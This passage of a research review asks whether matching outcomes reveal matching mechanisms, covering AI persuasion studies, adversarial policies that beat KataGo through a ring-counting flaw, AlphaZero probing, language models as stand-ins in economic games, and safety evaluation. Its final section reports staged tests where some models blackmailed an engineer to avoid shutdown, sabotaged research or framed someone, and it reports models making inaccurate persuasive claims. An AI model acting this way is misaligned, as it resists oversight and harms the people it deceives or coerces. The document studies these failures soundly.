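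These comparisons rest on fewer distinct texts than the 1,251 responses reported. The experiment used 56 claims and four prompts for Claude, which makes 224 arguments, but the analysis counts 672 Claude responses, exactly three times as many. Every count of individual words in the paper is also a multiple of three. The analysis probably includes each argument once for every person who rated it. This repetition leaves the averages about right but makes the differences look more statistically significant than they are. The differences in reading grade, vocabulary and overall moral language are large enough to remain significant after a correction, but several smaller ones, such as Claude's greater use of words about care and fairness, are not.

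In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, using 13,498 posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They compared the most and least upvoted human replies to each post with one reply from each of three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models' replies repeated words more, showed more explicit respect, looked more like textbook arguments and were closer in style to the original post. A simple classifier using such features could tell model replies from human ones more than 98% of the time. The scores for argument quality came from other trained models. The researchers didn't test whether the models' replies changed anyone's mind, so the study shows that the writing differs but not that it has a similar effect.

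The studies also disagree about how model-written arguments differ from human ones. Carrasco-Farré found a more varied vocabulary in the model's arguments, while Dönmez and colleagues found a less varied one. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) examined about 65,000 model-written texts in six languages and found a more varied vocabulary but less complex syntax than in human persuasive writing. Some of this conflict may come from the measures. Carrasco-Farré used perplexity, which tends to rise as a text gets longer because new words keep appearing. Dönmez and colleagues divided the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall with length because common words repeat. The models and prompts also differed. When Carrasco-Farré looked only at arguments that Claude wrote in the role of a persuasion expert, they were no harder to read than people's.

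### Writing a message and changing a mind

Carrasco-Farré concludes that there is "no equivalence in process despite equivalence in outcome". That is correct if "process" means the wording of the arguments. But a persuasion score depends on how the model or person composes a message and how that message changes a reader's mind. The wording is the output of the first mechanism and the input to the second.

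Differences between a model's text and people's are limited evidence about how the model composes it, because they may come from its instructions. In the debate experiment, GPT-4's contributions were shorter than people's and used "you" less often. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at a time and to address its opponent directly only if the opponent did so first, instructions that would have changed a person's writing too.

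Text analysis can also miss differences that affect persuasion. Giving GPT-4 personal facts about its opponent made it significantly more persuasive but barely changed the measurements of its writing style. It may have chosen different arguments for different people, which a count of pronouns and emotional words would not detect.

Some researchers have tried to test whether models understand the arguments they make. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* reports that models swayed both participants and audiences in informal debates but could not show that they understood the structure of those debates, such as whether a claim had supporting premises. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, generated 192 debates between people and models. Models dominated when crowdworkers compared how persuasive the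 debaters were. When a system applied formal rules of argument to decide who had won, models did substantially worse and people remained competitive. Like a human speaker, a model can therefore sound persuasive without having the stronger argument.

Showing that messages differ in style does not show how they persuade readers, because the differences may not cause the effect. Carrasco-Farré points out that the effects of two features might cancel out. If complex sentences made Claude two points less persuasive and moral language made it two points more persuasive, it would tie with the human writers. It would also tie if neither feature had any effect. The paper makes no causal claim, and its data could not support one.

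A stylistic explanation that fits one experiment can easily fail in another. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) traced part of a model's advantage to emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the models used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive.

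Psychologists often distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which readers weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent authority. Both can produce the same change in opinion, though changes through the central route tend to last longer. Hölbling and colleagues found that studies of model persuasion almost never measure which route readers take. In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, the models' effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders', though the human effect that remained was too small to measure well. This is indirect evidence that the models didn't simply overwhelm people with long, fast replies, because an effect produced that way should have faded faster.

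### Which strategies worked

To learn what changes readers' minds, researchers have to vary the message and measure the effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts in each conversation. One was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The others suggested a strategy, such as telling stories, or a combination of strategies.

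The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two approaches with good support in earlier research did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. The result for moral reframing makes it less likely that moral language explains why models persuade people, although using more moral words is not the same as moral reframing.

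Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims also produced larger persuasive effects, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. Information density explained 44% of the variation in these effects across all conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had already trained as assistants. Because the researchers varied the prompts and not the number of claims, something else that changed with the prompts, such as tone, could account for part of this association.

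Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. The debate experiment suggested a larger benefit, but it had only about 150 debates in most conditions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also found mixed results for personalisation.

### More claims and less accuracy

An automated checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy was often lower where persuasion was higher. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Other changes had these effects:

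| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 to make up information | No clear change | −2.5 |

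Hackenburg and colleagues think false claims are more likely a by-product of trying to supply a lot of information than the cause of persuasion. The first two rows might suggest that false claims persuade people, but in the last two, accuracy could rise or fall with no clear change in persuasion. The test with made-up information is weak evidence for the by-product explanation, because the instruction added so few false claims that even a real effect would have been hard to detect. A comparison across all conditions is better evidence, because those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

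The 2026 experiments similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

Those experiments are also the clearest case of similar effects by different means. Limiting the models' length and speed reduced their claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and brought their persuasive effect down to that of the coached debaters. But the limited models still made more than twice as many claims as the debaters. Coaching had added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the debaters made between four and five.

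The number of claims therefore can't be the whole explanation. If it had mattered as much here as it did between the limited and unlimited models, the limited models should have led the debaters by three or four points. The debaters seem to have gained more from each claim, perhaps by choosing or explaining their points better, though no experiment has tested this.

Strategies that change opinions may not lead people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to a model. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of strategies. Across conditions, the effects on attitudes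 and on signing had no detectable correlation. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If models and people have similar effects on attitudes, that is therefore weak evidence that they would be similarly effective at getting people to act.

### Why the means matter for risk

Suppose an evaluator learns only that a model shifts people's opinions by ten points. The effect might come from true evidence, false claims, the amount of text or messages tailored to each person, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others.

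If the model persuades people with true evidence, they may end up better informed. They could still hear only one side, which access to opposing arguments would address. False claims call for fact-checking and training that rewards accuracy. Developers would have to do most of that work, since participants rarely noticed the errors.

Limits on length and speed would reduce the volume. In the 2026 experiments, they cut the models' effect by 4.2 points but left them as persuasive as coached elite debaters. Restricting access to personal data would prevent some tailoring but, judging by the largest experiments, would make little difference to how persuasive the models are. Privacy may still be a good reason to do it.

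A persuasion score can also make a useful safeguard look like a failure. Suppose a company replaced every false claim its model made with a true one. If true and false claims persuade people equally well, the model would still move opinions by ten points. An evaluator who saw only that number would conclude nothing had improved, even though the model had stopped misleading people.

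## Games and strong play with weaknesses people do not share

Although a game has a clear winner, a win rate depends on the opponents, just as a persuasion score depends on whose opinions the researchers measure. In Go, programs that would beat any professional in normal play have lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

### What a rating measures

Go and chess players usually compare their strength by Elo ratings, which summarise past results in one number. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the expected share of wins is

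1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 600 to about 97%. The Elo formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often.

Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents once each, with a 99.9% chance of beating 999 of them and a 3% chance of beating the last. Its average-case performance is an expected win rate of 99.8%, almost the same as if the last opponent had been like the others, but its worst-case performance is 3%. A rating measures only average-case performance, and only against opponents the program has played. The open-source Go program KataGo has mostly played other versions of itself. Its training site bases its ratings on more than two million of these games and warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated as a result.

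### Groups, liberties and loops

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, which are the empty intersections next to it, as *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) explains. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When opposing players each try to capture the other's group, the group with fewer liberties is usually captured first, so players constantly have to judge how many each group has.

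In Go, a group of stones sometimes forms a large ring around enemy stones. Researchers call this a cyclic group. A person judges it like any other group, by counting each empty point once.

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For a given position, the network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries out sequences of moves, and each step is called a "visit". KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the strongest version at the time was superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move, and more than 600 rating points above the top human at 512.

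### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary played many games against that version and was trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, so the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo, then with stronger ones as it improved.

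The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The computer rules in force gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

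They repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a very different adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. The adversary captures the whole ring and wins the game. These were its results when it used 600 visits per move itself:

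| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The adversary also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the passing fix did not cause these losses. More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

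Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. No single Elo rating fits the adversary's results. Its record against KataGo, which is far stronger than the best human, would place it more than 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to human amateurs would place it below ordinary club players.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

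### How KataGo probably misjudges a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties simply by having each stone add its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum to the other. This total eventually reaches an end if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring it can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties again.

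Suppose a ring has three liberties and the group it is racing against has five. A count that goes around the ring three times gives nine, so the ring seems to be winning comfortably when it is about to lose.

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. The faulty count is therefore right nearly all the time, and a correct one would need extra memory to track which points it had already counted. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that the rings that do appear often have enough liberties to survive anyway. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. In the terms used for reasoning benchmarks, the faulty count is a shortcut that ordinary games almost never expose.

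The best evidence for this account comes from editing positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the network stopped misjudging the position. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap. The network's internal activity was similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed activity in the same parts. These results link the error to the ring, but they don't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu describes. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea.

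Other Go programs share the weakness. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had trained independently, and all three badly misjudged rings. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Hard tasks may well push systems towards similar solutions, but these programs seem to have converged on one that people don't use.

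### Is the comparison with people fair?

One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that a computer might find a weakness in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play if it could practice against a perfect simulation of him for millions of games. Nobody has run that test on a person, so we can't rule out that people have hidden weaknesses too. People also learn between games, whereas the version of KataGo in these experiments didn't change and kept making the same mistake.

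The objection works against the broad claim that human play is more robust than machine play, but it doesn't explain away this weakness, because people don't need special preparation to avoid it. Amateurs beat the adversary, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, note that even novices can easily learn to defend against the attack. KataGo plays better than professionals in ordinary games but fails on positions that a club player handles easily, which is hard to explain if it judges groups the way people do.

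### Repeated defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence further and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained a new adversary against each defended program:

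| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used rings, which differed in size and in what they enclosed. A person would find the variants about equally easy to deal with. KataGo's defence against one variant often failed against the next, so it had probably learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than a general way to judge them.

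The defences did make attacks require more compute, and some attacks failed when KataGo searched further. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but also did worse against deeper search.

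The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. If rings were hard only because convolutional networks pass information from neighbour to neighbour, a transformer should have handled them better. The result does not count against the other part, that rings are too rare in self-play for a network to learn them properly. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither copy would choose.

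Since those tests, KataGo has added transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its older ones. According to its training site, the project first officially supported them in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. Researchers do not appear to have published an attack on them, so the 56% figure describes the May 2024 network and may be too high or too low for the current one. The earlier experiment gives no reason to expect that switching to a transformer alone will solve the problem, but the new networks may also have learned from many more ring positions.

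A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Commentators still expected him to lose, but he won by building secure territory and avoiding complicated fights. Three years earlier, Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot even though the bot had a nine-stone advantage. The versions and conditions differed, but the contrast is mostly that Shin played KataGo at Go in general, while Pelrine steered it into the one kind of position it misjudged.

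### Human concepts in a chess program

Chess provides evidence on the other side. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. If similar results told us nothing about mechanisms, we would have little reason to expect human chess ideas inside it.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas with probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict some feature of a position from the network's internal activity. If **z** is the list of activity values for a position, a linear probe predicts

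concept = **w** · **z** + *b*

where the researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* to fit a set of example positions, then check the predictions on new ones. The concepts included whether a king is in check, which side has more material, and how safe each king is. Probes could predict many of them well, and much better after AlphaZero had trained than before. The network's evaluations also came to imply roughly the piece values that chess books teach, with a queen worth about nine pawns and a rook about five.

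A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves or arrived at the concept as people did. AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from people's. Early human players strongly favoured advancing the king's pawn two squares on the first move, and later generations tried a wider range of openings. AlphaZero began by trying all the first moves about equally and then narrowed its choices.

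In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people do not already have. They looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from worse lines. They kept a direction only if it could help another program choose better moves and was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

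Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The sample is small, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the format. Still, the result suggests that strong players can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

AlphaZero therefore shares many concepts with people and also has some that people lack. The same training method can also leave serious gaps. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a Go-playing copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. A researcher who finds human concepts in a network can reasonably say that it resembles people in some respects, but can't infer from those concepts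 how it would handle a position designed to trick it.

### Guessing what others will guess

Go and chess are too complicated for anyone to write down a player's full strategy. Economists often use much simpler games, in which a few possible strategies each predict exactly what a player will do. Some researchers now give these games to language models, partly to test whether the models could stand in for human participants.

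In the guess-the-number game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-*k* reasoning is a theory of how people choose. Level-0 players pick without thinking about the others, so their picks average about 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and picks two thirds of 33, or 22. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as *k* grows.

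Suppose five players choose 50, 33, 33, 22 and 22. The average is 32, and two thirds of that is about 21.3, so the two level-2 players, who chose 22, win. If a sixth player reasons all the way to 0, the average falls to 26.7 and the target to 17.8. The level-2 players still win, because 22 is much closer to 17.8 than 0 is. A player does well by judging how far the others will reason, and can lose by reasoning further than they do. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, people's choices clustered around 33 and 22.

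If a language model also picks 22, it may have reasoned through two levels. But the game appears in many textbooks and articles, so the model may instead have learned that 22 is a good answer. An evaluator can separate these explanations as Pfungst did with Clever Hans, by changing the task so that they predict different answers. If the rule becomes *half* the average, two levels of reasoning give 12.5, while a remembered answer is still 22.

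A less familiar game makes remembered answers less likely. In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for a whole amount of money from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice, but 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on. In a study Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, 62% of students asked for 18 or 17, two or three steps down from 20.

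Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave this game to language models in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, and nearly all the approaches they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. The reasons for failure varied unpredictably and included the language of the instructions and the role the researchers assigned to the model. Those models are now old, and current ones may reason further or match people better. But the sensitivity to language and role is still a reason to check any match under more than one set of instructions.

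### The same choices from different strategies

Even a perfect match in one game may not identify the strategy behind it. Suppose that a player chooses A or B while someone else chooses left or right, and receives these points:

| Choice | If the other chooses left | If the other chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 1 |

A level-1 player assumes the other player chooses at random, and picks A because it has the higher average payoff (6, versus 5 for B). A cautious player also picks A, but because it has the higher worst-case payoff (5, versus 1 for B).

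Real players aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers usually fit a model in which better options are only more likely. A common one is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)))

where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the values a strategy assigns to A and B, and λ measures how consistently the player picks the better one. At λ = 0, choices are random. Researchers calculate how probable the observed choices would be under each strategy, and look for the strategy and the λ that make them most probable.

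If people are cautious with λ = 0.25 and a language model is a level-1 player with λ = 1, then λ times the difference in points is 1 for both (0.25 × 4 and 1 × 1), so both choose A about 73% of the time. More rounds of this game would not tell them apart.

Raising the 9 in the table to 13 does separate the two strategies. B's average payoff is now 7, so the level-1 model chooses A 27% of the time. B's worst payoff is still 1, so the cautious people still choose A 73% of the time. If 70 of 100 people chose A in the new game, that result would be more than 10¹⁷ times as probable under the cautious strategy as under the level-1 strategy.

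Experimenters often want a model to stand in for people so they can predict how people would respond if the payoffs changed. Here, an experimenter who had checked the model only on the original game would have found a perfect match, and would then have predicted a fall of 46 percentage points that did not happen. Training a model on human choices, as with Centaur, can improve its predictions for games like those in the data, but two strategies that fit those data well may still disagree on a new payoff table.

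The spread of choices matters too. In the guess-the-number round with five players, the average was 32. Five runs of a model that always picks 32 would have the same average, but they would show none of the differences in reasoning level that an experimenter might want to study. A model can more safely stand in for people when testing instructions or looking for payoffs that separate two theories, because the experimenter can then run the chosen version with people.

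## Safety evaluations and the reasons behind good behaviour

An experimenter who sees a model match people perfectly in one game can still make a wrong prediction about the next. Safety evaluators take a similar risk when they test a language model on a limited set of prompts and use the results to predict how it will behave with millions of users. They usually score refusals of harmful requests, violations such as blackmail in a staged scenario, or verdicts on moral dilemmas. How well a good score predicts behaviour in untested situations depends partly on why the model behaved well.

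Suppose one model refuses every request that contains the word "poison", and another refuses requests that would help someone cause harm. Both refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour, so a test made up entirely of such requests would give both a perfect score. But only the second model helps a parent who asks what to do for a child who has swallowed poison, and only the second refuses to say which garden plants would make a neighbour's tea deadly.

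### What a safety score measures

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass–fail rate, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms.

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

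estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of requests and sexual content for 5.93%. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. The refusal rates are only 13 percentage points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts. It also ignores severity, even though one harmful answer about self-harm could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

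A safety score depends on the scorer as well. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and combined each one's prompts with each one's scorer, meaning the AI judge together with its instructions and scale. They tested 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, so all five scorers judged the same responses. These are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

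| Scorer taken from | What it looks for | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A serious violation of policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The models' behaviour is identical in every row. Across the whole study, results varied more with the scorer (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than with the prompts (9.9 points). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because they had only 13 models.

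The models' ranking varied less than their scores. When the researchers left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rated almost everything unsafe, Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models. Two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. In the middle of the ranking, a model adapted for finance moved across nine places. The benchmarks also ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Two benchmarks could easily disagree about which of two mid-ranked models is safer.

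### Moral performance and moral competence

Moral verdicts are harder to score than refusals because reasonable people disagree about them. Even so, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes chatbots whose moral answers seem comparable to the columnist's. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that many people even prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to the columnist's.

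In a paper published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence, adapting Chomsky's contrast between performance and competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that refuses to help with a fraud because people would lose their savings is responding to a relevant consideration, but it may not be if it refuses because the request resembles others it learned to refuse.

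Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these cases apart the facsimile problem. A model may have seen many of the standard dilemmas in training, along with what philosophers wrote about them. It can then produce a fitting verdict and argument without having worked out either. Haas and colleagues still think competence is worth testing for, because it would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well across a very large number of situations.

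One proposal is to test models with new questions that they are unlikely to have encountered before, designed so that a familiar-looking answer is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and an unusual overlap of family relationships. A model that only matched the pattern might condemn the arrangement as incest, although no incest took place.

They also want evaluators to vary the details of each question. Suppose a model has to judge whether Anna may lie to her husband about where she spent the evening. Its verdict should change if she was having an affair rather than planning his surprise party, but not if the evening was a Tuesday rather than a Monday. A model whose verdict changes in both cases, or in neither, is not tracking what matters morally.

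Existing models have failed checks of this kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Haas and colleagues cite models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice. These failures are good evidence that the models concerned lack competence. Passing is weaker evidence of competence, because a check can exclude only the facsimiles it was designed to catch. But a facsimile that responded correctly to every relevant change and ignored every irrelevant one would be as useful as competence for predicting behaviour within the range of those changes.

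*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies and found that all but one scored models' verdicts, and that 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Almost all presented scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Only one gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract those facts. Such a test might give a model a week of hospital emails that mention a doctor's mistake once, instead of asking whether a doctor may hide a mistake. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to notice what matters "moral sensitivity". They want evaluations to test it, judge the quality of the reasoning, and accept any reasonable verdict instead of one correct answer.

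Scoring models' reasoning again raises the problem of unfair test conditions. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, compares models' open-ended analyses with lists of points that philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write such lists. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points in its lists, compared with 70.9% in its open-ended analyses. The low scores therefore partly reflected what the models included in their answers.

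Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 86.2% of the points in its lists, compared with Gemini's 83.6%. In its open-ended analyses it covered 53.5%, compared with Gemini's 71.9%. Either nearly all models know which considerations matter, or a long list makes it too easy to cover the points. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that writing a list shows knowledge, while an open-ended analysis requires a model to organise that knowledge into an argument.

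Another way to test for a facsimile is to challenge a model's arguments. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas. They classified each of the models' arguments by type, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and then asked the critical questions for that type. They reasoned that a facsimile should fail when someone questions its individual steps. The models mostly defended their arguments well.

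That result counts somewhat in the models' favour, but books and articles also contain many replies to objections, so a model could reproduce a defence just as it could an argument. The study also found that, for every model compared, the argument in the reasoning was of a different type from the one in the final justification on at least 20% of dilemmas. Some of these mismatches may be classification errors, since a single AI judge assigned the types. The researchers also had only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning.

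### Training on good conduct and training on reasons

The best evidence that a model's reasons matter for predicting its behaviour comes from training experiments. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, an AI agent with a goal discovered that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude.

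The researchers began with training scenarios built like the test, in which the AI could reach its goal by unethical means. In one dataset, the AI always behaved well but often did not discuss the ethics. For another, they gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. With these instructions, its responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong. They removed the instructions before training.

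In a third kind of dataset, which was quite unlike the test, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The AI faced no dilemma itself and took no action. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three staged tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word pieces in which models process text.

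| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so anyone who saw only the staged tests would have judged the two models about equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit of how the models behaved in other situations. Training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

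Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test.

Two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of reasons. In the first, both datasets showed the AI behaving well in scenarios like the test, and adding ethical reasoning cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%. The second used the advice dataset, in which a model had rewritten each answer to fit more closely with *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

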